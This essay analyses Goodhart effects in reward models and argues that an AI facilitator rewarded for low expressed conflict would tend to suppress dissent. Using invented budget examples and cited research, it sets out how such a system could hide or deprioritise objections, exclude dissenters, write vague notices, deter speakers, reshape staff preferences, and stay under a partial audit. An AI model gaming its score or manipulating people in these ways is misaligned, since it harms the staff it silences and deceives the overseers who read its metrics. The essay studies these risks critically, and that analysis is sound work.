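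When G and ξ are independent and light-tailed, and G has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected goal indefinitely. This can fail when G and ξ are not independent. In one example, G is normal, and the error is zero except when G lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a wider spread than G. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of G. But nearly all the highest scores come from cases where G is between −1 and 1, so extreme selection cannot raise the expected goal much above 1.

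Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found evidence favouring light ones. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores of the Starling 7B-alpha reward model looked roughly normal. The scores of a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B looked similar on random strings of tokens, while Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling overrates. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of divergence but raise the average score by less than 0.03. Both models are small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

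But it is evidence about M, and applying the theorem requires evidence about ξ. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for M to be light-tailed when G and ξ are both heavy-tailed, and don't expect it in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think it may well happen, because large values of G and ξ with opposite signs cancel out. For a conflict count, the second view is more plausible. When someone gives up on filing an objection, G is one lower than if they were content and ξ is one higher, so M is the same. Nobody could therefore tell from the scores alone how many such people there are.

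Light tails also don't explain why performance on the goal falls as language models train against reward models, a drop researchers have measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and goal.

One response is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers whose probability has risen by a huge factor. The order-2 version averages, over the trained model's answers, how many times likelier each has become, then takes the logarithm. KL divergence takes the logarithm before averaging, so a single enormous ratio barely affects it. The order-2 Rényi penalties for the two rows of the table above are 11.5 and 18.4, so the penalty rises as the manoeuvre becomes more extreme.

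Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for errors whose tail shrinks at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to scale, for some θ above zero. That range includes many heavy tails, though not power laws. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and goal closer together than KL penalties did. But a Rényi penalty only limits how much a system can gain from rare errors, so it would do little about a common one, such as scoring silence as calm.

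### Is harm the default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues much more broadly that a strong Goodhart effect, in which the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated and the expected goal falls, is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. Designers cannot define the goal G mathematically, so they cannot know the tail of the error ξ. A thin tail is unlikely because the error can grow in any respect the proxy omits. Since nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, the paper concludes that developers should limit it by either stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

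Further optimisation isn't always harmful when the error has a thicker tail than the goal, although Maier and colleagues write that avoiding the strong effect requires the error to have the thinner tail. An exponential error has a thicker tail than a goal confined between 0 and 1, yet the expected goal merely levels off. Even a power-law error, if it is independent of the goal, only brings the expected goal back to its starting value. For the expected goal to fall below that value, the error and the goal must be dependent. Such dependence is quite likely in practice, but it has to be argued for separately.

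Not knowing the shape of the tail is also a poor reason to think it is heavy. Maier and colleagues concede that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and nobody has shown that AI training usually resembles those in which further optimisation does harm.

Maier and colleagues have a better argument about the breaking point. A company cannot tell from the scores alone where it lies, as the example with its peak near m = 4 illustrates. The company could still watch for it by surveying staff privately each time it increased the pressure on the facilitator, and stop when unhappiness began to rise. This works only if the company can undo the damage, whereas Maier and colleagues worry about an irreversible loss of control over AI, where noticing the harm afterwards would not help. Their argument is a good reason for caution when mistakes are permanent, but it does not establish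 how likely harm is.

### What the proxy leaves out

Optimisation can also do harm when the proxy contains no random error but omits something the designer values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who values several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the objective. More of any attribute is better, and limited resources force trade-offs between them.

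Their first theorem is that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes, and score higher, so optimisation would not yet have converged.

Suppose a forum has 10 units of attention to divide between calm (c) and openness to objections (d). The proxy counts only c, but the true value is √c + √d, so each extra unit of either adds less value than the one before.

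| Calm c | Openness d | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the forum starts at (2, 8), moving the first three units from openness to calm improves it. Past (5, 5), each further unit does more harm by reducing openness than good by adding calm, and past (8, 2) the forum is worse off than when it began. The proxy rises at the same rate throughout. Managers who looked at the early results would correctly conclude that rewarding calm had helped.

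Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value first grows and eventually drops below its starting level, whichever two attributes the designers include in the proxy.

Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The forum example does not meet the last condition, because openness cannot go below zero. The value therefore never falls below 3.16, which is about a quarter less than at the start.

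The model also suggests when to intervene. If the proxy includes the attributes that matter most at the moment, and the system wastes nothing, small improvements in the proxy are real improvements. The designers must then revise the proxy before the balance changes. In the forum, they must stop rewarding calm at (5, 5). Forbidding the system to change openness would also prevent the harm, but when all 10 units are in use, it would prevent any gain in calm as well.

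This argument depends on a trade-off between calm and openness. A facilitator that settles disputes well may increase both for a while, as long as the forum's members are using their attention inefficiently. The theorem applies once that inefficiency is gone, or sooner if reducing openness is the easier way to raise the score.

### When the score is a count that stops at zero

The results about tails concern what happens as M grows without limit. With a conflict count, M can never exceed zero, and once every forum is at zero, selection can't raise it further. The KL theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires ever rarer answers with ever higher scores. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their effect. In a company of a few hundred people, G and ξ are bounded too.

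Limits of this kind don't make optimisation safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that the true reward always lies between −1 and 1. It still identifies conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, defined as a result well below what an untrained system acting without any knowledge would achieve. Under these conditions, random behaviour is harmless and the danger comes from the system's competence. Limiting its capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces good results. The conditions describe complex environments, where specifying a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information. A facilitator with three possible actions works in a far simpler environment, though one that could redesign all of a company's communications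 would be closer to meeting the conditions.

The count M is bounded, and when it reaches zero, ξ equals −G, so anyone who objects has not filed. A score of zero could therefore mean that the forum's members are content or that some of them object silently.

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 working groups. Members agree in 100 of them, and 90% of those groups record no objections. Members disagree in the other 900, and 20% of those groups record no objections. That makes 270 groups with no objections, of which 90 agree and 180 disagree. A group with no objections therefore has a 1/3 probability of agreeing, compared with 1/10 for all groups, so the absence of objections is weak evidence of agreement.

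Now a facilitator makes objecting harder, and silence among the disagreeing groups rises from 20% to 60%. The number of quiet groups rises from 270 to 630, which looks like success, although no group has changed its mind. The probability that a quiet group agrees is now 90/630, or 1/7. If silence among the disagreeing groups reached 90%, a group's silence would be no evidence either way about whether it agrees, because agreeing and disagreeing groups would be equally likely to be quiet. Beyond 90%, a quiet group would be slightly less likely than average to agree.

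Another facilitator might settle half of the disagreements and leave everyone as free to object as before. There would then be 550 groups that agree, 495 of them quiet, and 450 that disagree, 90 of them quiet. About 85% of the quiet groups would be in agreement. But only 585 groups would be quiet, compared with 630 under the facilitator that settled nothing, so a company that chose the facilitator with more quiet groups would pick the wrong one.

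## Conflict, consensus and dissent

Telling a settled dispute from a silenced one requires more exact terms than "conflict" and "agreement".

### What people hold and what they voice

Underlying disagreement is the difference in people's beliefs, values or interests, whether or not they voice it. Expressed conflict is disagreement that people voice and someone records, such as objections, complaints and hostile replies. Expressed conflict is smaller than underlying disagreement when people don't file their objections in the staff forum. It can also be larger, as when people argue for an hour and then find that they meant the same thing.

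Dissent is voiced disagreement with a majority, an authority or a conversation partner. Suppression occurs when people express less conflict but reasons or a fair settlement have not reduced their underlying disagreement by as much. Suppression in this sense is sometimes right. For example, a moderator who deletes death threats suppresses conflict, because the person who wrote them is no less angry.

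Consensus is real or apparent agreement among the members of a group on a statement or decision. Suppose managers propose moving the weekly stock count from Friday to Sunday, and none of five employees objects. Ana has read the reasons and thinks Sunday is better, so she agrees. Ben thinks Sunday is a mistake, but he accepts that the managers may decide and was free to refuse, so he consents. Chloe still prefers Friday but compromises by accepting Sunday in return for Mondays off. Dev dislikes the plan but acquiesces because he expects resistance to be useless. Ella has not replied, which could mean any of these things or that she is on holiday.

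Ben and Chloe still disagree with the managers, but the matter has been settled fairly for them. A good facilitator can therefore leave a lot of underlying disagreement unresolved. The difference between Ben and Dev is whether each could really have refused, which the forum's record doesn't include.

### Three hard cases

An employee complains that no buses run early enough on Sundays, and a week later she withdraws the complaint. She may have done so because a manager arranged a lift, which would settle the disagreement, or because she gave up. In *A Qualitative Exploration of the Perspectives on Medication Error Among Healthcare Professionals*, a nursing officer admits to often not reporting errors because they doubt a report would change anything and want to avoid paperwork. Nobody had to threaten this officer into silence, but fear matters too. *The Relationship Between Barriers to Medical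 Error Disclosure and Patient Safety Culture*, a survey of 792 nurses in China, found that financial concerns were the greatest barrier to disclosing errors. The company could ask people why they withdraw complaints, but those with most to fear would be the least likely to give the true reason.

Another employee writes, "I'm sure you have thought of this, but will the Sunday team have keys?" This is dissent without hostility, so it would add to a count of objections but not to a measure of hostile language. A facilitator rewarded for few objections therefore has a reason to discourage the question, while one rewarded for a civil tone does not.

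A third employee posts that the fools in purchasing have bought ladders that slip on wet floors, and the ladders do slip. Researchers who study teams distinguish relationship conflict from task conflict. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) list personal taste, values and interpersonal style as subjects of relationship conflict, and the distribution of resources, procedures and the interpretation of facts as subjects of task conflict. The post contains both kinds. Deleting it removes the warning along with the insult, but leaving it up may lead the purchasing team to stop reading the forum. The facilitator could instead log the fault and ask the author to drop the insult, but a single conflict score does not reward it for the extra work.

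### What a conflict score records

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a more careful measure than a count of objections. They adapt a model of public controversy to groups of people and AI systems. Each agent holds at most one goal in each problem area, and an agent without a goal there conflicts with no other agent. For any two goals, c is the probability that they are incompatible, from 0 for fully compatible goals to 1 for mutually exclusive ones. Each agent also has a weight w, from 0 to 1, for how much it cares about the area. The score for an area is the average of c · √(w₁w₂) over all pairs of agents. If every agent has a weight of 1, the score is the probability that two randomly chosen agents hold incompatible goals.

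In one of their examples, the agents are a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. The score is 0.09 for groceries, where all three want roughly compatible things, and 0.42 for household goods, where the shopper wants to avoid impulse purchases and the recommender aims to maximise the bill. If the recommender wore down the shopper's resolve until the shopper's weight was zero, the same formula would give a household score of only 0.08, even though the shopper would be buying unwanted goods.

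The score can therefore fall because the agents or their preferences have changed. In a hypothetical team of ten, five people want the stock count on Friday and five want it on Sunday. All ten care fully about their goal, and the two goals are mutually exclusive.

| What happens | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 |
| A compromise makes the two goals mostly compatible (c = 0.2) | 0.11 |
| The Friday side almost stops caring (w = 0.04) | 0.11 |
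| Four of the Friday side go quiet, and the analyst records them as having no goal | 0.11 |
| Good reasons persuade four of the Friday side | 0.20 |
| Four of the Friday side leave, and Sunday supporters replace them | 0.20 |

Simulations by Kierans and colleagues show the same behaviour. With two goals in one area, the score falls to zero when one side stops caring, and it falls as the population becomes more alike. They consider these properties intuitive, which is reasonable for a description of how much conflict exists at a given moment. The properties would become a problem if someone rewarded a system for lowering the score, and Kierans and colleagues suggest that their approach could lead to better training procedures.

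The model has an advantage over the forum's count because it is based on the goals people hold, whether or not they voice them. But Kierans and colleagues leave open how anyone would learn those goals, and an analyst who inferred them from forum posts would be back to measuring expressed conflict. Fixing the membership and the weights at the start would stop a system from improving its score by driving people out or wearing them down. Even then, the score would not distinguish people who changed their goals for good reasons from people the system had manipulated.

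### Dissent and knowledge

John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) implies that a facilitator would do damage even if it silenced only people who were wrong. He argued that anyone who silences an opinion as false assumes that they cannot be mistaken, when the opinion may be true or partly true. Even if it is entirely false, people who never hear their own view challenged come to hold it as a prejudice, forgetting the reasons for it and eventually losing much of its meaning.

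Experiments support part of this. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) describes groups of seven to nine male students who compared the lengths of lines and announced their answers aloud. All but one student in each group worked with the experimenter and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. On those trials, the 123 real subjects agreed with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though people judging such lines without pressure err less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the subjects never agreed with the wrong answer.

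The unanimous wrong answers reflected both agreement and acquiescence. In interviews afterwards, some of those who had yielded said they had concluded that they were wrong. Others had suspected that the majority were merely following the first speaker, or were misled by an optical illusion, but had gone along anyway.

When one other person gave the right answers, Asch's subjects made only a quarter as many errors. To find out whether the partner's accuracy or dissent was responsible, Asch also tried a dissenter whose answers were even further from the truth than the majority's. Errors fell to 9%. The size of the majority mattered much less than its unanimity, since subjects made errors on 31.8% of trials against three opponents and 31.2% against fifteen. When the partner joined the majority after six trials, subjects yielded about as often as those who had never had a partner. By analogy,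 a facilitator that removes the only dissenter from a thread may also lose the objections of people who would have followed.

The correct line was obvious in Asch's experiments, however, so his results show that a dissenter helps people report what they already see. They don't show whether a dissenter helps people find something out.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. In most of the groups, each member received only some of this information, selected so that the best candidate looked worse than the rest. These groups could discover the right choice only by pooling what their members knew.

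Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference chose the best candidate 7% of the time (2 of 28). The rate was 26% (12 of 46) when members disagreed but were all wrong, and 62% (26 of 42) when one member of a divided group favoured the best candidate from the start. Divided groups talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for like-minded groups. The members of one like-minded group named their favourite, found that they agreed, and ended the discussion without mentioning any of the information.

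Mistaken dissent therefore helped, as Mill would have expected, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), and assignment was not fully random because the experimenters had to form the groups partly by people's existing preferences. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also report that a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus found no such benefit. In that experiment, 12% of groups given information meant to divide them chose correctly, compared with 24% of groups given information that favoured a single wrong option. The disagreements were also real, so the results may not carry over to people assigned to play devil's advocate.

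Giving group members the full information worked better than dissent. All 19 groups whose members had it chose the right pilot, whereas about three-quarters of the groups with only mistaken dissent still chose the wrong one. A facilitator that got people to share what they privately knew might therefore help more than one that only encouraged argument.

### Finding faults

In a 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected well-led units to have fewer errors. Instead, detected error rates were higher where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, which summarises the paper. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* puts the gap between the best and worst units at more than tenfold.

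Edmondson then brought in a second researcher to observe and interview the staff, without telling him what she had found. The units differed greatly in how they treated mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes some managers as punitive and reports that one nurse who had made an error felt treated like a naughty two-year-old. In the more open units, managers discussed their own mistakes with staff. Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. She thought willingness may have the greater influence where errors have serious consequences.

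Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors, so the open units may really have made more of them. But given the observer's account, under-reporting in the punitive units is the more plausible explanation.

Other research often finds the opposite correlation. In the review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, four of six studies linked better safety attitudes to fewer medication errors. *The relationship between patient safety culture and patient safety competency* found that the odds of medication errors were 48% lower for each one-point rise in nurses' comfort with speaking up. Several studies in the review relied on nurses' own accounts of errors, so under-reporting could affect their results too.

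These findings are compatible with Edmondson's explanation. If speaking up helps staff prevent errors, there will be fewer errors to report, but staff will report a larger share of them. The number of reports can therefore rise or fall, so a hospital cannot tell from that number alone whether it is becoming safer.

### Dissent as a claim to justice

Some objections contain no new information. If the lowest-paid staff have complained about Sunday work for years, the managers already know. The staff want them to do something about it.

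In his 1963 *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, Martin Luther King Jr. replied to clergymen who had called the city's civil rights demonstrations untimely. He distinguished negative peace, the absence of tension, from positive peace, the presence of justice. He argued that the demonstrators had exposed existing tension so that people could deal with it, rather than creating it. On this account, measuring only open conflict would misplace the start of the trouble at the protest.

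The political theorist Chantal Mouffe goes further in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), arguing that a democratic society cannot reach a consensus that excludes nobody. Any settlement reflects a balance of power, and those who lose by it need a way to contest it later. She wants politics to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Adversaries must share some commitment to liberty and equality, although they interpret these differently.

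King's argument applies fairly directly to workplaces, since a quiet forum can also be unjust. Mouffe's needs more care because she is writing about how citizens share power, whereas a company that has chosen a supplier of ladders can reasonably close the discussion. Even if every settlement excludes someone, not every exclusion is necessarily unfair. Her argument is strongest where the same people keep losing.

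### The case for less conflict

Experiments in which a little dissent improves a decision can make dissent at work look more beneficial than it is. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, 2013) presents a meta-analysis of 116 studies covering 8,880 groups, which de Wit first published with Greer and Jehn. Group performance was negatively correlated with relationship conflict (−0.16) and with process conflict, which is disagreement over who does what (−0.15). It had essentially no correlation with task conflict (−0.01). But groups with more task conflict had less trust (−0.45) and lower satisfaction (−0.24), so even the most useful kind of conflict seems to have drawbacks.

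Twelve years later Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, repeated the exercise with 268 samples and found stronger negative correlations:

| Type of conflict | de Wit | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Relationship | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Process | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| Status (over rank within the team) | Not studied | −0.38 |

Yuan and colleagues estimate that the correlation for task conflict varies widely, from −0.48 to 0.30 across the middle 80% of settings. In both analyses, the correlation was lower in samples where task and relationship conflict tended to occur together. De Wit also found a slightly positive correlation among top management teams, but the later analysis found no noticeable difference for such teams.

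These correlations don't show that arguing made the teams perform badly, because failing teams have more to argue about. Yuan and colleagues found a stronger negative link between task conflict and performance when members rated their own team's performance, and when researchers measured both at the same time. A bad mood could account for some of that. The studies also measure something different from the pilot experiment. De Wit defines conflict as a process arising from incompatibilities or differences that group members perceive, while Schulz-Hardt and colleagues arranged for people to hold different preferences before they met. A team could hold many different views and discuss them so well that nobody would call it conflict.

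The evidence still gives a company good reason to reduce personal hostility. Harassment can also silence people. If one abusive employee drives five colleagues out of the forum, removing the abuse may increase dissent. Mill himself would have allowed a newspaper to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but thought the state could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

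Bad-faith obstruction is harder to identify. An employee might file forty objections to a proposal, each requiring a written answer, in the hope that the budget will expire before all are answered. Managers who dislike criticism will be tempted to see this motive everywhere, so it is safer to judge conduct by asking whether the employee names anything that would meet the objection, and whether they respond to the answers or only file the same point again.

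Settling disagreements is also valuable, because people who never stop arguing about when to count the stock never count it. Asch, Mill and King did not value conflict for its own sake. Asch worried about conformity, but he called consensus an indispensable condition of life in society, provided that each person contributes to it independently. Mill thought that human well-being could almost be measured by the number and importance of the truths that people no longer dispute. King wanted protest to force the city's leaders to negotiate.

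### A test for valuable dissent

Dissent can be valuable even if the dissenter is mistaken. It is worth having if it could still affect the current decision or a later one and if, without it, either the decision-makers would lack a fact, a reason, or an understanding of who would be worse off, or someone would wrongly believe that the group was unanimous.

The form of an objection may still do harm, so the next step is to check whether the harm can be removed without losing the content. The point about the slippery ladders passes this test, but the insult to the purchasing team does not. The question about the keys passes as it stands. The complaint about the buses also passes unless someone has dealt with the problem, and the employee's withdrawing it doesn't show that anyone has. A threat that makes no claim about the proposal fails.

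An objection usually loses value with repetition. Once managers have properly answered it, filing it for the fortieth time adds almost nothing unless it brings new evidence or shows that more people now share the concern. But if the managers avoided the point in their answer, the objection is as valuable as it was the first time.

The test requires judgement, though not advance knowledge of who is right, so it matters who applies it. Managers defending their own proposal have an incentive to find that an objection adds nothing, and so does an AI facilitator whose score rises with every objection it removes.

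## The argument that minimising conflict suppresses dissent

The general argument against rewarding an AI system for low conflict has five premises:

1. The system's score counts expressed conflict.
2. Expressed conflict can fall without anyone settling the dispute.
3. Some ways of making it fall like this are cheaper than settlement.
4. The system can use those ways, and its objective does not penalise them.
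5. Some of the dissent that disappears is valuable.

The conclusion is that strong optimisation of such a score will tend to suppress valuable dissent.

If silence is easier to produce than agreement and scores just as well, a system under enough optimisation pressure will produce silence, whether or not anyone intends it. The argument doesn't apply to a system that cannot hide or deter objections, or that loses points for doing so. Even when all five premises hold, suppression is only a tendency. A weakly trained system may never discover the easy ways to silence objections, and the objections it removes may be worthless.

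### A facilitator with a budget

Suppose staff file 20 objections to the plan for a new warehouse, and 8 of them report real faults, such as a fire door that opens onto a loading bay. The facilitator has 20 units of effort. Settling an objection takes 5 units, because someone has to investigate it and then change the plan or negotiate. Hiding one takes 1 unit. These figures are invented.

| What the facilitator does | Effort spent | Objections left on record | Fault reports hidden |
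|---|---|---|---|
| Settles 4 | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Settles 2 and hides 10, all at random | 20 | 8 | 4 on average |
| Settles 1 fault report and hides the 12 objections that report no fault | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Hides all 20 | 20 | 0 | 8 |

The facilitator gets its best score by hiding every objection, which loses all eight fault reports. Settling one objection takes as much effort as hiding five, so any mixture of the two scores worse. With 100 units of effort, the facilitator could also reach zero by settling all 20 objections, but that would score no better than hiding them.

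A facilitator that could recognise the fault reports could remove the other 12 objections and leave the managers seven reports to read. The managers might like that result, but it scores worse than hiding every objection. The 12 removed objections may also have value. Mistaken dissent seems to have helped the student groups that were choosing a pilot, and some of the 12 may come from people whom the plan treats unfairly.

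### Ways to lower the count

A facilitator can settle a dispute by getting the plan changed, answering a question or arranging a fair compromise. This usually requires someone to give up time, money or part of the plan. The facilitator can also lower the count of disputes in several ways without settling them.

An AI system that minimises conflict can hide an objection by ranking the comment last or closing the thread early, and the objector may still believe that the managers have read it. It can also exclude people, for example by opening the thread only to staff who supported the previous plan. The others still object, but the company no longer measures their disagreement.

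Vague wording can also keep the count down. If a notice makes every other Sunday a working day, people know what to oppose. If it says "fair weekend cover" instead, people who want Sundays off and people who want overtime can each read it as a promise to them. This works only if readers don't notice the vagueness, since obvious gaps prompt objections. The dispute returns when the first rota appears, after the thread has closed with a good score.

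The facilitator can also deter people from speaking, or change what they want. As with the long objection form, an auditor would find nothing missing from the record.

### Deterrence and self-censorship

An AI facilitator could deter objections by forwarding each one to the objector's line manager. It may also be able to deter them without the threat of punishment, because people censor themselves when they think no one else agrees with them.

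In 1974, the German researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who sense they are in the minority tend to keep quiet, which makes the other side look larger and discourages more of them from speaking. AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence* gives a workplace example. Several employees have doubts about an initiative, but each takes the others' silence for agreement and nods along, so the initiative appears to have unanimous support.

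The economist Timur Kuran (1989) applies a similar idea to revolutions. People who dislike their government tend to hide their wish for change while the opposition seems weak. Kuran calls this preference falsification. A government can therefore look secure and then lose its support after the opposition appears to grow slightly.

This kind of self-censorship can make dissent remarkably easy to suppress. In another invented example, ten employees oppose a plan. One will object whatever happens, another will object after seeing one objection, another after seeing two, and so on up to an employee who waits for nine. All ten object if the facilitator does nothing, but if it hides the first objection before anyone sees it, nobody else files one. At the rates in the warehouse example, hiding that objection takes 1 unit, while settling all ten would take 50. Hiding one objection is enough only because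 the employees wait for one another. If all ten were willing to speak first, the other nine objections would remain.

These theories have stronger evidence that the mechanism is possible than evidence of how common it is. Noelle-Neumann started from a puzzle in the 1965 West German election, when the two main parties were level in voting intentions but expectations about who would win swung sharply. AURA Lab reports that she traced the gap to changing perceptions of the climate of opinion. But news coverage could also change expectations without making anyone fall silent.

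Kuran's examples have a different weakness. In an interview with the political writer Yascha Mounk, Kuran includes the Iranian Revolution, the Arab Spring and the Brexit vote among the surprises that falsified preferences help to explain. But these are all events that happened. When a country or a forum stays quiet, an observer can't easily tell whether its members are hiding their discontent or have little of it.

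### Changing what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can change the preferences by which people judge them. The usual mathematical model of an AI system's task has one fixed reward function, which scores each action. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can alter that state.

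In one of their examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates conspiracy content at first, so showing it to him scores −100. Seeing it also changes him, and from then on he values each such item at +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur, showing him the content scores a total of 100 over three steps, and more after that. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy under this objective is to always show him conspiracy content, although he would originally have wanted the system never to do so.

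Another example more closely resembles the forum. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, which developers trained to maximise her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging her does. Alice ends up eating badly and is genuinely content. Similarly, a facilitator could spend a year telling staff that good colleagues don't mind working on Sundays, and some would stop filing objections because they no longer minded.

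An anonymous survey would expose a buried button but not this. It would find fewer people who object, so the goal as the forum example defines it would have improved along with the count, and the gap between proxy and goal would not have grown. This is still suppression, because neither reasons nor a fair settlement reduced the disagreement.

This is mathematically indistinguishable from honest persuasion, so someone has to judge which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in the Bob example, but not its structure, can make the influence seem desirable. For example, a safety course might annoy staff at first but leave them glad they took it.

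Optimising for everyone's initial preferences does not avoid that judgement. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, and he later loses interest, the system will steer him back to conspiracy theories. On the forum, such a system could steer staff back to views they had dropped for good reasons. Pursuing people's initial preferences can even turn them against those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but living as one would make him averse to it.

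Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system. All of them either risk encouraging undesirable influence or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. Their evidence consists of small constructed examples and proofs, which show what behaviour an objective would reward but not whether a real system would learn it.

### Would settlement pay in the long run?

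Hiding an objection may take more resources over time than settling it. Suppose that each hidden objection in the warehouse case reappears after a month unless the facilitator hides it again, and that the facilitator has a budget of 100 units for the year. Settling all 20 objections in January uses the whole budget and keeps the record clear through December. Hiding them uses 20 units a month, so the budget runs out at the end of May and all 20 objections stay on record for the other seven months. A facilitator scored on the whole year should therefore settle the objections.

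The result changes if the company instead provides 20 units a month and does not let the facilitator save any. The facilitator can hide all 20 objections every month and keep the record clear. A facilitator that settled four a month would have 16, 12, 8 and 4 objections on record before reaching zero in May. It would score worse for the year, even though it had solved the problem for good.

Optimising over a longer horizon also has mixed effects on a recommender's influence on users. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's engagement now but reduces their trust later. Optimising only for the next click therefore favours clickbait, while a longer horizon discourages it. This was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

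But a longer horizon can also make it worthwhile to change what people want. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of models in which one irreversible act changes a person's preferences. If the average reward afterwards is higher than the best average available without the act, a system that looks far enough ahead will always choose it. An employee who has permanently stopped minding Sunday work will never complain about it again. A facilitator scored over ten years rather than one month therefore has less reason to hide that employee's objections, but more reason to wear the employee down.

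Suppressed conflict might also return by itself and raise the count. In the example of the ten employees, someone might pin the hidden objection to a canteen noticeboard, and all ten may then object at once. If this happened often and quickly, a facilitator would learn that suppression was likely to raise the count.

However, Kuran's account gives little reason to expect the conflict to return quickly. Opposition can stay hidden for years, and even people who want it to surface may not see it coming. In the interview with Mounk, Kuran recalls that a few weeks before the February Revolution, Lenin told an audience that he would never live to see the great revolution. A training process that scores each thread when it closes would miss a conflict that resurfaced years later. The conflict may also come back as resignations, a strike or an accident at the fire door, which would harm the company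 without adding to the forum's count of objections or lowering the facilitator's score.

### Can the company forbid suppression?

Rules can stop a system from suppressing dissent when the system has few possible actions and people can observe them. If the facilitator may only suggest changes to the plan, and other software handles objections, the facilitator can't hide a button. It might still suggest vaguer wording, so someone would need to check for that too.

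A partial ban may do much less. Suppose an auditor looks for hidden objections in the warehouse case and restores any it finds to the record. Hiding all 20 still scores better than settling four unless the auditor finds at least 16. If each objection found counts as two, finding eight makes the scores equal. The penalty needed therefore depends on how much suppression the auditor can detect, and discouraging objections or using vague wording is harder to detect than deleting objections.

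A ban on influencing people's preferences has the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that must let people's preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this rule is to do nothing. A facilitator that obeyed the rule could not explain a plan to staff if doing so might change their minds.

### Would weak optimisation be safe?

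The company could instead limit how hard it optimises the proxy. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that using a proxy may be fine if nobody optimises it too hard. Neth uses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimisation eventually drives every feature that the proxy omits to its minimum. Neth stresses that this is a long-run result. It does not show how soon the damage starts.

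In the forum, that depends on which change removes the most objections per unit. Suppose a wrong date in the warehouse plan caused six of the 20 objections, and correcting it takes 1 unit. The facilitator will correct the date first, because no other use of that unit removes as many objections. A company that stopped there would have benefited from using the score. The original case has no such easy correction. With only 5 units, the facilitator can settle one objection or hide five, so it starts hiding them immediately. Neth also allows for cases where optimisation makes things worse from the start.

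Neth finds Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm inadequate because it shows only that optimisation would be harmful if some omitted feature could fall far enough, and because it excludes any measure of value that has a lowest possible level. Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. When this condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than at the start.

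Whether a forum meets this condition depends on how well it already works. The earlier forum has 10 units of attention and a value of √c + √d, where c is calm and d is openness. If it maximises calm, it ends at c = 10 and d = 0, with a value of 3.16.

| Starting point (c, d) | Value at the start | Change after maximising calm |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 4.24 | −1.08 |
| (1, 1) | 2.00 | +1.16 |

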